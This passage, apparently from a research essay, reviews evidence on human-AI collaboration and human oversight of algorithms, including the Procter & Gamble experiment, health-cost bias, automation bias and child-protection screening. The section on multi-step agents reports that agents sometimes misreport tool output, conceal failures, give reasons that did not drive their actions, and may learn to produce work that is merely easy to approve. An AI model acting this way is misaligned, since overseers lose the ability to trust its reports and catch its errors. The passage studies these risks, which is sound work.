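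People also don't have to finish defining the problem before the AI starts. *When Humans and Large Language Models Collaborate* proposes a framework in which people and language models discover and define problems together, and gives cases from product development and social innovation. If a social worker asks a language model why a child might come to school hungry, it can suggest low pay, illness, a delayed benefit payment or neglect, some of which a busy agency might overlook. People then decide which explanations to pursue.

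In *Wicked Problems: A Novel Approach Using Artificial Intelligence and Scenarios*, Kathleen Locklear (2025) has the more modest aim of better preparation, which doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. She proposes combining AI with scenarios, which are accounts of how the future might unfold, and works through the steps of a standard risk management process with climate change as the example.

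This division of labour sounds sensible, but these works are conceptual and do not measure whether it improves decisions. The best evidence on that comes from experiments with open-ended work.

### An experiment at Procter & Gamble

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The journal version covers 791 professionals who spent a day in mid-2024 developing product, packaging, communication or retail ideas for their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4, which newer language models have long since surpassed. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

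Experts with backgrounds in business and technology then rated the 550 proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or how. Each proposal received more than three ratings on average. The table gives quality in standard deviations above the average for people working alone without AI.

| | Average quality | Share of proposals rated in the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| One person, no AI | 0 | 5.8% |
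| Pair, no AI | +0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. The gain of 0.37 corresponds to a rating about 10% higher. Pairs with AI had the highest average, but it was not significantly different from the average for pairs without AI (p = 0.24). Their lead over those pairs in top-rated proposals was also uncertain.

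AI also changed the kind of proposal people wrote. When working alone without AI, researchers favoured technical ideas and commercial staff favoured market-oriented ones. This difference largely disappeared when they used AI, which supports the claim that AI helps people search beyond their own specialism.

The experiment gives less support to the idea that AI can widen the options while people's judgment stays as good as before. Each participant or pair wrote five initial ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about 50% of the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that the AI may have affirmed people's first thoughts where a colleague would have objected, or that people may have understood ideas less well when AI had helped develop them. The ideas chosen with AI were still better on average because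 the whole set was better. AI-assisted proposals were also more similar in meaning, so an organisation could end up with better individual proposals but a narrower range of them, contrary to what Raisch and Fomina would hope.

The experiment included no proposals written by the AI alone, so it can show whether people did better with AI than without it (augmentation), but not whether people and AI together did better than either alone (synergy). The missing comparison matters because many participants submitted text in which the AI had written more than three-quarters of the sentences.

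Knowledgeable raters who did not know how each proposal was produced preferred the AI-assisted ones for novelty, impact and business potential. Feasibility ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. Polish may explain this preference, since people working alone wrote about 380 words each without AI and nearly 900 with it. Among participants without AI, longer proposals did not score higher, which suggests that raters were not simply rewarding length, although they may respond differently to fluent AI-written text.

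The ratings can't show whether any of these products would succeed, because the researchers did not observe later development or sales. They also reflect criteria the company already uses. That is reasonable for a firm whose staff broadly agree that they want products people will buy, but this agreement means the task was only mildly wicked, even though it was open-ended. If a county asked child protection managers to rate plans for families, high scores would show which plans managers approve of. Parents might rate the same plans differently, and averaging the two groups' scores would hide the disagreement that made the problem wicked.

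### Choosing a target tames the problem

A predictive model learns to predict a recorded quantity, called its target. Whoever chooses the target decides which problem the model addresses. An organisation that wants to rank a language model's ideas faces the same choice.

The best-known example of what can go wrong comes from American health care, where hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more appointments. These programmes are expensive, so hospitals use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained a widely used algorithm's inputs and predictions, along with later outcomes, for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients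 at a large academic hospital.

The hospital wanted to know who needed care, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Predicting cost made some sense because sicker people usually cost more to treat, insurance claims record costs in detail, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. The algorithm also worked as designed. Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, and the algorithm did not use race as an input.

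But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. At the threshold for automatic referral to the programme, which was set at the top 3% of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients' care also cost about $1,800 less a year than that of White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport, work and childcare, and to lower trust and worse treatment within the health system. An accurate prediction of cost therefore underestimated Black patients' need. The researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. This raised the simulated Black share of automatic referrals from 17.7% to 46.5%.

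They then trained new algorithms on the same kind of data with different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the target was total cost, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The algorithm trained on chronic conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients: its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% with the cost target. Both targets were defensible, and the algorithms performed similarly on most other measures, so a developer comparing accuracy alone might not have noticed how much the choice of target changed the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group.

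Doctors had a chance to correct the scores. The system referred patients with scores in the top 45% to their own doctors, who saw further information about them and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Among patients with similar scores, picking at random would have given 18.3%, which is not statistically distinguishable from the actual figure, while picking those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. Eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected enrolment, so not all of the shortfall reflects doctors' judgment, but involving doctors did not make up for a poor target.

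Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the company that made the algorithm confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. The company worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with health. Chicago Booth reports that this reduced bias by 86%, while NIHCM, a health care research foundation, reports an 84% reduction from a change that included chronic conditions in the prediction.

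A better proxy can make a large difference. But the researchers found the fault by comparing cost with a second measure, illness, which nearly everyone accepts is closer to the programme's purpose. Even then, they had to choose between counting conditions and predicting avoidable hospital visits, and they had to assume that the patients in greatest need would benefit most. On a more wicked problem, people may not agree on any second measure. Someone who thinks a child welfare agency should keep families together will not accept court-ordered removals as a measure of success, however accurately a model predicts them.

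### When outcomes are known only for some cases

The hospital knew what it had spent on every patient, but a child protection agency's own decisions affect which outcomes it sees. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) called this the selective labels problem. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns from, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines who gets one. A bank finds out whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan. A county learns much less about a family when a screener dismisses the call than when an investigator visits.

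Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 calls from the north of a county and 1,000 from the south. If every call were investigated, judges would remove 100 children in each area. Screeners investigate 600 northern calls and 300 southern ones, chosen at random, so the courts remove 60 northern children and 30 southern ones. A model that treats every other child as safe would estimate that northern children face twice the risk, even though the two areas differ only in how often screeners investigated.

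Training the model only on investigated calls would solve the problem if screeners chose calls at random, as they do in this example, where 10% of investigated calls lead to removal in both areas. Real screeners don't choose at random. Suppose the southern screeners respond to something the database does not record, such as fear in a caller's voice, and the 300 calls they choose include 60 of the 100 children. Then 20% of the investigated calls lead to removal, but only about 6% of the 700 dismissed calls would have. A model trained on the investigated calls would greatly overestimate the risk to families like those whose calls the screeners dismissed.

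Once the county uses the model, the scores influence which outcomes the county observes. If a family receives a low score and the screener dismisses the call, the county may have no record showing that the score was wrong. Testing the model on later data may not reveal the mistake, because those data have the same gap.

This problem has partial remedies. Lakkaraju and colleagues made use of differences in leniency between decision makers, since outcomes exist for some cases that a stricter colleague would have decided differently. This works only if cases reach lenient and strict decision makers more or less by chance. An agency could also look for outcomes that do not depend on its own decisions, such as hospital records of injuries. Or it could investigate a random sample of low-scoring calls, which would give the cleanest data but would subject families to an intrusive visit just to collect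 it.

### When experts supply the right answers

When outcomes are unavailable, developers often ask experts what the right answer is. The term "ground truth" makes the experts' answers sound more certain than they may be. *Every Ground Truth is a Human Construction* recounts that people who interpret images taken from a distance have used the term since the 1960s, and that one definition is information measured directly at ground level. In machine learning, it often means only the information that developers assume to be true.

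For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital as its managers assessed five AI tools. The tools had impressive published results. One that estimated a child's bone age from a hand X-ray had an AUC of 0.989. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But none of the five tools met expectations in the hospital's own trials.

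When the managers looked for the reason, they began to doubt the answers they were judging the tools against. As one manager put it, "is the radiologist right? We don't know!" For bone age, they had averaged the opinions of two senior radiologists, but radiologists use different reference atlases and their estimates vary. The mammogram tool had been trained on biopsy results, yet the hospital mostly compared it with one radiologist's reading, so when the two differed, either could have been wrong. In published comparisons, radiologists also had to judge mammograms without the patient's earlier images, which put them on equal terms with the AI but left out something they always check in practice.

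The same caution applies to some experiments on synergy, such as the one in which Agarwal and colleagues judged radiologists and an AI against a panel of specialists. Agreement with a good panel is useful evidence, but a correct finding by a person or a model will count as an error if the panel missed it.

A radiologist may be uncertain whether a patient has cancer, but the patient either has it or does not, and asking more radiologists or waiting a year should help establish which. Two social workers may agree on every fact about a family and still disagree about whether the state should intervene. A model that accurately reproduces the average of their views has learned a compromise between them rather than a correct answer.

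### Learning from poor feedback

Missing and misleading outcomes also affect how much people can learn from experience. The psychologist Robin Hogarth distinguished kind from wicked learning environments. In a kind environment, people get prompt and accurate feedback on their judgments, as a tennis player does on every serve. In a wicked one, feedback is late, missing or misleading. Hogarth's example was a New York doctor in the early twentieth century who had a reputation for spotting typhoid before patients showed symptoms. Because the doctor felt patients' tongues without washing hands in between, the examinations gave them the disease, and each correct prediction made the doctor more confident.

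Hogarth's use of "wicked" differs from Rittel's. Reading mammograms is a tame problem with a wicked learning environment, because the answer exists but may take a year to emerge. Wicked problems usually have wicked learning environments too, and people also disagree about which outcomes count as success.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein asked when people should trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman was known for documenting errors of judgment, and Klein for studying firefighters and others who make good decisions quickly. They agreed that the signs an expert can observe must be reliably related to what happens next, and that the expert must have had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn those relationships. Firefighters and nurses can often meet both conditions, while people who pick stocks or make long-term political forecasts usually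 can't. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

They also observed that professionals may have real expertise in some parts of a job but not in others. An experienced hotline screener may be very good at telling when a caller is confused or hiding something, because a few more questions often settle it. The same screener has little chance to learn which children will be safe in two years. A manager who trusts the screener's intuition about callers therefore has no particular reason to trust it about children's future safety.

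A model has some advantages in these conditions. Kahneman and Klein noted that where the signs are weak but real, statistical formulas often beat experts because they detect those signs better and use them consistently. But a model must learn from recorded outcomes. When the target is removal within two years, developers must wait two years to learn a call's full outcome, and by then the county's policies or the families who use its services may have changed. If screeners dismissed certain kinds of calls, the model has little reliable evidence about them. And if people disagree about whether removals were justified, more data will help the model predict removals but won't settle the disagreement.

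Combining a person with a model does not necessarily fix this, because both may have learned from the same past decisions. If an agency has long investigated one neighbourhood more than another, its staff will remember more problems there and its database will contain more of them. When the screener and the score agree, they may seem to confirm each other even though neither is based on independent evidence. Guo and colleagues' result applies here, since combining two judgments helps little when they share the same errors. Berger and colleagues' re-analysis suggests that feedback might help people work better with the AI, but an agency can't rely on this if it has no feedback to give.

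### Does AI weaken an organisation's judgment?

Two scholars at Kozminski University in Warsaw draw opposite lessons from problems like these. Jemielniak (2026), in *The Optimization Trap*, argues that AI often makes organisations' decisions less rational even as it improves their predictions. He takes rationality to include choosing the best means to a fixed goal, but also noticing when a category does not fit a case, seeing a problem differently, and asking whether a goal is worth pursuing.

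He thinks AI erodes these abilities in four ways. Organisations pursue a proxy measure and forget the goal. Staff defer to the machine's recommendation. The data leave out details that matter, as when an automated benefits system required a fixed address and turned away homeless people who qualified. And precise answers discourage people from asking whether they have the right question. If a manager explains why an employee was not promoted, the employee can dispute the reasons, but a score is harder to argue with because it looks like a measurement.

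Przegalinska (2026), in *Rationality, Augmentation, and the Limits of Critique*, replies that Jemielniak compares real AI systems with ideal organisations. People in organisations also cling to bad targets, force cases into categories and ignore warnings. She cites research on the Challenger disaster, which did not involve AI, in which routine and culture at NASA kept people from recognising that something was going wrong. A collection of AI failures can show what designers should avoid, but only a comparison could show that organisations reason worse with AI than without it. She describes the existing evidence as mixed.

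She also argues that formal systems can make an organisation more reflective, because people can examine and challenge a written rule more easily than a habit of mind. In her view, the health-spending study is a reason to choose better proxies and check them for bias.

Each of them can find support in that study. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the bias to its source because the algorithm had a stated target and a complete set of predictions, and they could test how a different target would change the results. Nobody could do that with the private judgments of thousands of doctors. But the industry had used cost as its standard target for years, and hospitals had little reason to question it because the scores were well calibrated. It took outside researchers with unusual access to the data to discover the problem.

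Przegalinska is right that Jemielniak's general claim needs a comparison with organisations that do not use AI, which he does not provide. His narrower point still holds, because the advice to "choose a better proxy" helps when people can recognise a better one, but on a wicked problem they may disagree about that too. She accepts that current narrow systems can't check whether a problem has been framed correctly. Language models can suggest other framings when asked, so this limit is less absolute than it was, but the organisation still needs people who will ask and have the authority to act on the answer.

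### What an organisation can still measure

An organisation that can't score its decisions as right or wrong can still test whether they are consistent. It can give its staff or the AI the same case twice, or change a detail that should not matter, such as a name or the order of the facts. Lebovitz and colleagues note that the same radiologist may estimate bone age differently from the same image on different occasions. In child protection, it is unfair if a family's treatment depends on who answered the phone, whatever the goal of the service should be. But consistency is not enough, because a system can apply a bad rule consistently, as Jemielniak points out.

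Reviewers can also assess the reasons for a decision without knowing how the case turned out, which stops them from mistaking luck for judgment. They can check whether the facts cited are in the file, whether the decision maker considered another explanation, and whether the reasons are specific to this family. The blind ratings at Procter & Gamble show that an organisation can do this on a large scale. For a wicked problem, the reviewers should include people with different interests, and the organisation should report each group's ratings separately. Reviewers should also check the facts, since a language model can write a fluent justification for almost any decision.

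Disagreement among experts is also worth measuring. An organisation can ask several experts to judge the same case independently, before they see the AI's output, and record how much their judgements differ. It can then give them more information and ask again. If their judgements converge, they probably disagreed about the facts, and better data or a better model may help. If they remain divided, the disagreement is more likely to be about values, and training a model on their average answer would hide it.

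Finally, an organisation can measure how easily it can undo its mistakes by tracking how many decisions it reopens, how long correction takes, and what harm remains afterwards. The hospital managers whom Lebovitz and colleagues observed took this into account. They were willing to go ahead with a tool that moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue, even if it sometimes wrongly marked a case as urgent, because a radiologist would still read every image. They were more hesitant about the two tools that diagnosed breast cancer. Similarly, a county could use a score to prioritise families for voluntary help, where a mistaken offer does a family little harm, before using one to decide whom to investigate.

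## Why do people fail to catch a machine's mistakes?

A person who oversees an AI system improves its decisions only by rejecting its output when it is wrong. To do that, they have to notice the error, trust their own view enough to act on it, and have the time and authority to act. Each of these can fail for different reasons, so a measure that addresses one may not help with another. As with the evidence on synergy, nearly all the evidence here comes from tasks with a known right answer.

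### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows that it is wrong. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, such as when a hotline screener sends an investigator because of a mistaken high score. They make errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, such as when a screener overlooks a worrying detail.

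Experts can miss a machine's mistakes, and so can people doing easy tasks. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research from 2004 in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule a computer's wrong advice in 33% to 48% of cases. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people sorted patterns of dark and light cells, some of them with advice from a biased AI. Those with the advice made more errors than those without it on one type of pattern, and almost none on the others.

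In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were correct, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, and others saw work with only one, which deserved a 2. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an AI had, then asked what mark the work deserved. The table shows how far, on average, the teachers' own marks were from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points out.

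| | Mark labelled as a colleague's | Mark labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (5 instead of 8) | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient (5 instead of 2) | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When a mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI. The raw difference was about 14%, or 22% after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the mark was too lenient, thinking it came from an AI made no clear difference.

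The AI label accounts for only a small part of these errors. Teachers who thought a colleague had marked the work were still 1.4 to 1.9 points off a mark they could have worked out from the list. Some may have wanted to reward effort, but much of the problem seems to be that people defer to any mark already on the page.

It is also unclear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness makes an AI look competent. But the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, although the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* gave non-experts a simulated medical task and found no evidence that the type of error affected their willingness to follow an AI.

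### When errors are rare

Checking a good system is dull, and most checks find nothing wrong. Suppose an official reviews 50 recommendations a day and one in 500 is wrong. The official will then see an error about once every two weeks, and it will look much like the 499 correct recommendations. Each day without an error gives the official another reason to check less closely. First impressions make this worse. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

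Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when a system starts to fail. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its advice to be correct for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that, and none of the last ten.

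The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. From the second block onwards they were more accurate than the AI, so they caught some of its errors, but less accurate than physicians judging the same recordings without advice. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly whether anything about the system had changed, 18 said it had.

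In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who noticed could have scored 100% by reversing its advice. As a further clue, the researchers paired the sound with a picture of a different recording. That makes it harder to say how much of the final drop came from the bad advice and how much from the mismatch.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

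People who start from a given figure or answer tend to adjust it too little, an effect known as anchoring. Official systems often encourage anchoring by showing the machine's assessment first and asking a person to confirm or change it. RisCanvi, a tool that officials in Catalonia use to assess whether prison inmates will reoffend, works this way.

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) used two experiments to simulate people making decisions with an AI's advice. In the first, 150 Spanish participants read witness testimony about three criminal cases and judged whether each defendant was guilty. A supposed AI assessed the first two cases correctly and the third incorrectly. Across the two experiments, wrong advice made people's judgments less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging for themselves.

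This suggests that people should commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues tested this by having half of their physicians classify each heart sound before seeing the advice, after which they could revise their answer. Answering first did not improve accuracy overall. In the last block, these physicians were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first.

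The physicians' unaided first answers stayed about as accurate throughout the experiment, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the AI's reported accuracy led the physicians to question their own judgment instead of the system.

That conclusion was reasonable at first. If a doctor is right 80% of the time, an AI is right 96% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the AI is right in about 86% of their disagreements. But the doctor would disagree with the AI on two or three of the first ten recordings and about eight of the last ten, and that increase should have raised suspicion. Someone who judges each case separately can easily miss it.

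The two studies may differ because people could form firmer views in one than in the other. Agudo and colleagues chose testimony that mostly pointed clearly to guilt or innocence, whereas a faint heart murmur leaves room for doubt. Making an initial judgment does little to protect people from the machine's mistakes if they abandon that judgment as soon as the machine disagrees.

### Having nothing else to go on

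A person needs a reason to think a particular output is wrong before they can reject it, but often they have only the information the machine has already used.

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 people in Switzerland to predict how American high school students had ranked in a national maths test. They saw nine facts about each student, such as favourite subject and family background. They could choose an estimate from a statistical model that used the same facts or one from another person, and knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. One group had to submit their chosen estimate unchanged, while the other could adjust it.

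Letting people adjust the estimate raised the share of choices in favour of the model from 66% to 73%. It also made people more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 compared with 41 on a 100-point scale). But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small ones, and tended to make smaller changes to the large-error estimates they did adjust.

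A plausible reason for this is that the largest errors probably concerned students who did much better or worse than their profiles suggested, and nothing in the profiles would have revealed this. A teacher who knew the student might have spotted the error, but a stranger given the same nine facts as the model had little chance. Participants also received no feedback on accuracy, as is common when officials use such tools.

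People may also count the same information twice, once in their own judgment and again in the AI's advice, as the radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues did. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that this double counting can make even informative advice harmful.

Overseers can therefore contribute more when they can find things out for themselves. A hotline screener who has spoken to the caller can compare the score with what they heard, while a manager who reviews the case using only the records behind the score has much less to compare it with.

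### Time and effort

Rejecting a recommendation usually takes more work than accepting it. Beck and colleagues asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured automation, and attitudes to AI predicted performance better than demographics did.

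These participants were online workers with little at stake, but officials face similar incentives when they have a queue of cases. Green notes that some agencies, including Allegheny County's, require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Such rules should discourage careless overrides but may also discourage good ones. People also anchor more strongly on an AI's answer when they have little time to decide, according to research that Beck and colleagues cite.

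### Loss of skill

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of automation* (1983) that automation undermines the people who supervise it. Organisations usually automate a task because a machine does it better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check the machine. Staff who no longer do the task get out of practice and lose track of what is going on, yet they must step in when the machine fails, which is often when the task is hardest. Green recounts that Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and adds that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one.

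Researchers have begun to look for this loss of skill among doctors. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published an observational study from several medical centres on whether endoscopists lose skill after using AI in colonoscopies. Because the study did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, it cannot fully separate the effect of AI from other differences between the doctors, patients or periods it compared.

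People can lose skill even while AI improves their results. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* reports that, in an analysis of 43 clinical trials, AI-assisted colonoscopies revealed more polyps than conventional ones. A hospital using AI could therefore find more polyps while its doctors become less able to cope when the system breaks down or gives bad advice.

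Doctors may also lose confidence before they lose skill. In the heart-sound experiment, the physicians' confidence in their unaided answers fell within 40 cases, but their accuracy did not. New staff who have always worked with the AI may never acquire the skill.

### AI agents that take many steps

Most of this research concerns systems that give one answer at a time. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching records, running software and sending messages, without a person specifying each one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make every part of oversight harder.

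Errors can build up over a long task even when each step is reliable. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are unrelated, a 50-step task will contain at least one error about 40% of the time. Yet someone who approves the steps one by one will find nothing wrong with 99 out of 100, so their attention is likely to drift. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users keep clicking to let the agent continue and stop paying close attention.

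Reading everything an agent produces is rarely practical, because it generates plans, reasoning, commands and messages faster than a person can review them. The agent's own account may also be wrong, since agents sometimes misreport what a tool returned, conceal a failure or give reasons that did not drive their actions. People therefore take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

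If people check only the final result, the agent may already have deleted a file, moved money or released private data. In a benefits office, an agent might match a claimant to someone else's employment record, then calculate an overpayment and draft a well-argued letter demanding the money back. The official who approves the letter would see consistent figures and no sign of the mistaken match.

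Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If developers train agents to win users' approval, tired users who approve anything fluent will reward agents for producing work that is easy to approve. Confident summaries and simplified plans would become more common, and errors would be harder to see.

In a position paper, Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them. They reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned to judge search results. A search engine returns a document for the user to assess, they argue, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen, and agents are improving too quickly for people to keep up. Their evidence that skills erode comes mainly from research on other systems and reports from software developers. This risk is plausible, but they have not measured it.

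### Rejecting good advice

People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. After seeing an algorithm make an error, they often avoid it even when it is more accurate than people overall. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, a review, says that physicians frequently dismiss accurate suggestions in favour of their first impressions. In the first block of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians who saw its advice were right 81%, so they must have rejected some correct advice.

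The same group trusted the AI too little when it was working and too much when it had failed. An organisation that only warns its staff against relying on the AI, or only encourages them to trust it, may just replace one mistake with the other.

It can be hard to say whether an override is a mistake. Green reports that judges in several American jurisdictions often override an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant before trial, which puts more people in jail. He counts this as evidence that overrides usually do harm. A judge who values preventing crime more than a defendant's liberty might disagree, and the algorithm's accuracy does not settle which of them is right.

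### What oversight policies assume

Many governments rely on human oversight to make algorithms acceptable. Green collected 41 documents that require or recommend such oversight, including laws and official guidance, as well as manuals and court rulings on risk assessment tools. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise the discretion of the person using the tool, and 7 ask for human involvement to be "meaningful".

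His first conclusion is that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign them off. Discretion helps only if people override the right cases, and most of the evidence he reviews suggests that they don't. Policies that ask for meaningful oversight do not define it precisely, but they typically expect overseers to have the authority to disagree with the system, to understand it and to avoid relying on it too much. However, authority alone does not improve people's choices, explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and automation bias persists even after training.

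Green also concludes that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty tools. Officials and the public worry less about an algorithm's errors if they believe someone will catch them. His main example is a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentences only if it changes some of them. He argues that if the court did not trust the score enough to let it affect a sentence, it should not have allowed judges to see it.

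The evidence for the first conclusion is broad but not uniform. Green cites a study in which Allegheny County's staff overrode many of their screening tool's errors. The second conclusion is harder to test. The documents show that agencies point to human discretion when critics question their tools, but not whether the agencies would have abandoned the tools without that defence. Ten of the 41 documents concern risk assessment tools that Green chose because they were controversial, so his counts may not represent oversight policies in general.

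### Did people have a fair chance to spot the errors?

Perhaps people do badly in these experiments because researchers give them too little information. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) argues that researchers can attribute poor decisions to bias only if a perfectly rational person could have identified the best decision from the information provided. Participants need to know what they can choose, what might be true, how the advice relates to the truth, and how the researchers will score their answers.

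Researchers also need to judge the decision by what was knowable at the time. Someone who takes an umbrella because the forecast gives a high chance of rain has decided sensibly even if it stays dry, and a study that counted this as an error would be measuring luck.

Hullman and colleagues applied this test to 39 studies from 2018 to 2021 that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions. Only seven studies gave participants enough information throughout, and another three did so in some conditions. Twenty-five did not, and four reported too little detail to tell. In 25 of the 39 studies, the researchers also assessed answers by a different standard from the one they used to reward participants.

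In *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*, the behavioural science writer Jason Collins (2025) raises broader doubts. He complains of weak theory, small samples and unavailable data, and says that fewer than 10% of the papers he has read share their data openly. The newer studies of teachers, heart sounds and emissions figures are better in one respect, because the researchers preregistered them, recording their plans in advance.

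The newer studies fare differently on Hullman and colleagues' test. The teachers could work out the fair mark from the list in front of them, so lack of information does not explain their errors. In the maths prediction experiment, participants knew how accurate the estimates were on average but had little way of telling which were far off. The physicians were given a performance figure of 96% for an AI that was right only half the time across the experiment, so their deference was partly a sensible response to false information. But real malfunctions mislead people in the same way, because the documentation still gives the old figure after the system has begun to fail.

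The criticism therefore weakens the claim that people are irrational more than the claim that oversight fails. Missing a heart murmur harms the patient just as much when the doctor's mistake was reasonable. Workplaces can also leave people as poorly informed as experiments do. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that officials disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, and that only 18% of the inmates it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. The low rate of disagreement alone doesn't prove automation bias, because the tool may be right about most inmates. But the software doesn't show officials the 18% figure, so they probably don't know how often a high-risk rating is wrong.

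People working on a wicked problem also lack an agreed standard for a good decision, so the software may influence which goal they pursue. Green describes experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about bail and sentencing. Those who saw a risk assessment gave risk more weight relative to other considerations. Even an accurate score can have this effect, so checking the score only for errors won't reveal it.

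## Which conditions make human oversight work?

People often fail as overseers in experiments, but some real agencies have had better results, including two that protect children. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to explain the difference. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can do this only if four conditions hold:

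- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does or what happens as a result.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know what would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose a course of action and carry it out, which includes being able to pay attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do what the role requires.

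A hotline screener protects nobody if they spot a wrong score but cannot change the decision, or if they can change it but are too exhausted to read the file. All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the job. They follow almost directly from what it means to reduce a risk on purpose, so the harder question is which working arrangements satisfy them.

### Power to change the outcome

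Screeners in Allegheny County have real power over most of the calls their tool scores. In its early years, the tool labelled the highest-risk calls "mandatory" to investigate, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff still dismissed about a third of these calls.

Other agencies formally grant this power but discourage or prevent staff from using it. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a Polish example in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to change the category, but some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared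 scrutiny from above.

Lack of power may also affect how people see their role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less connected to the crash than those who had one.

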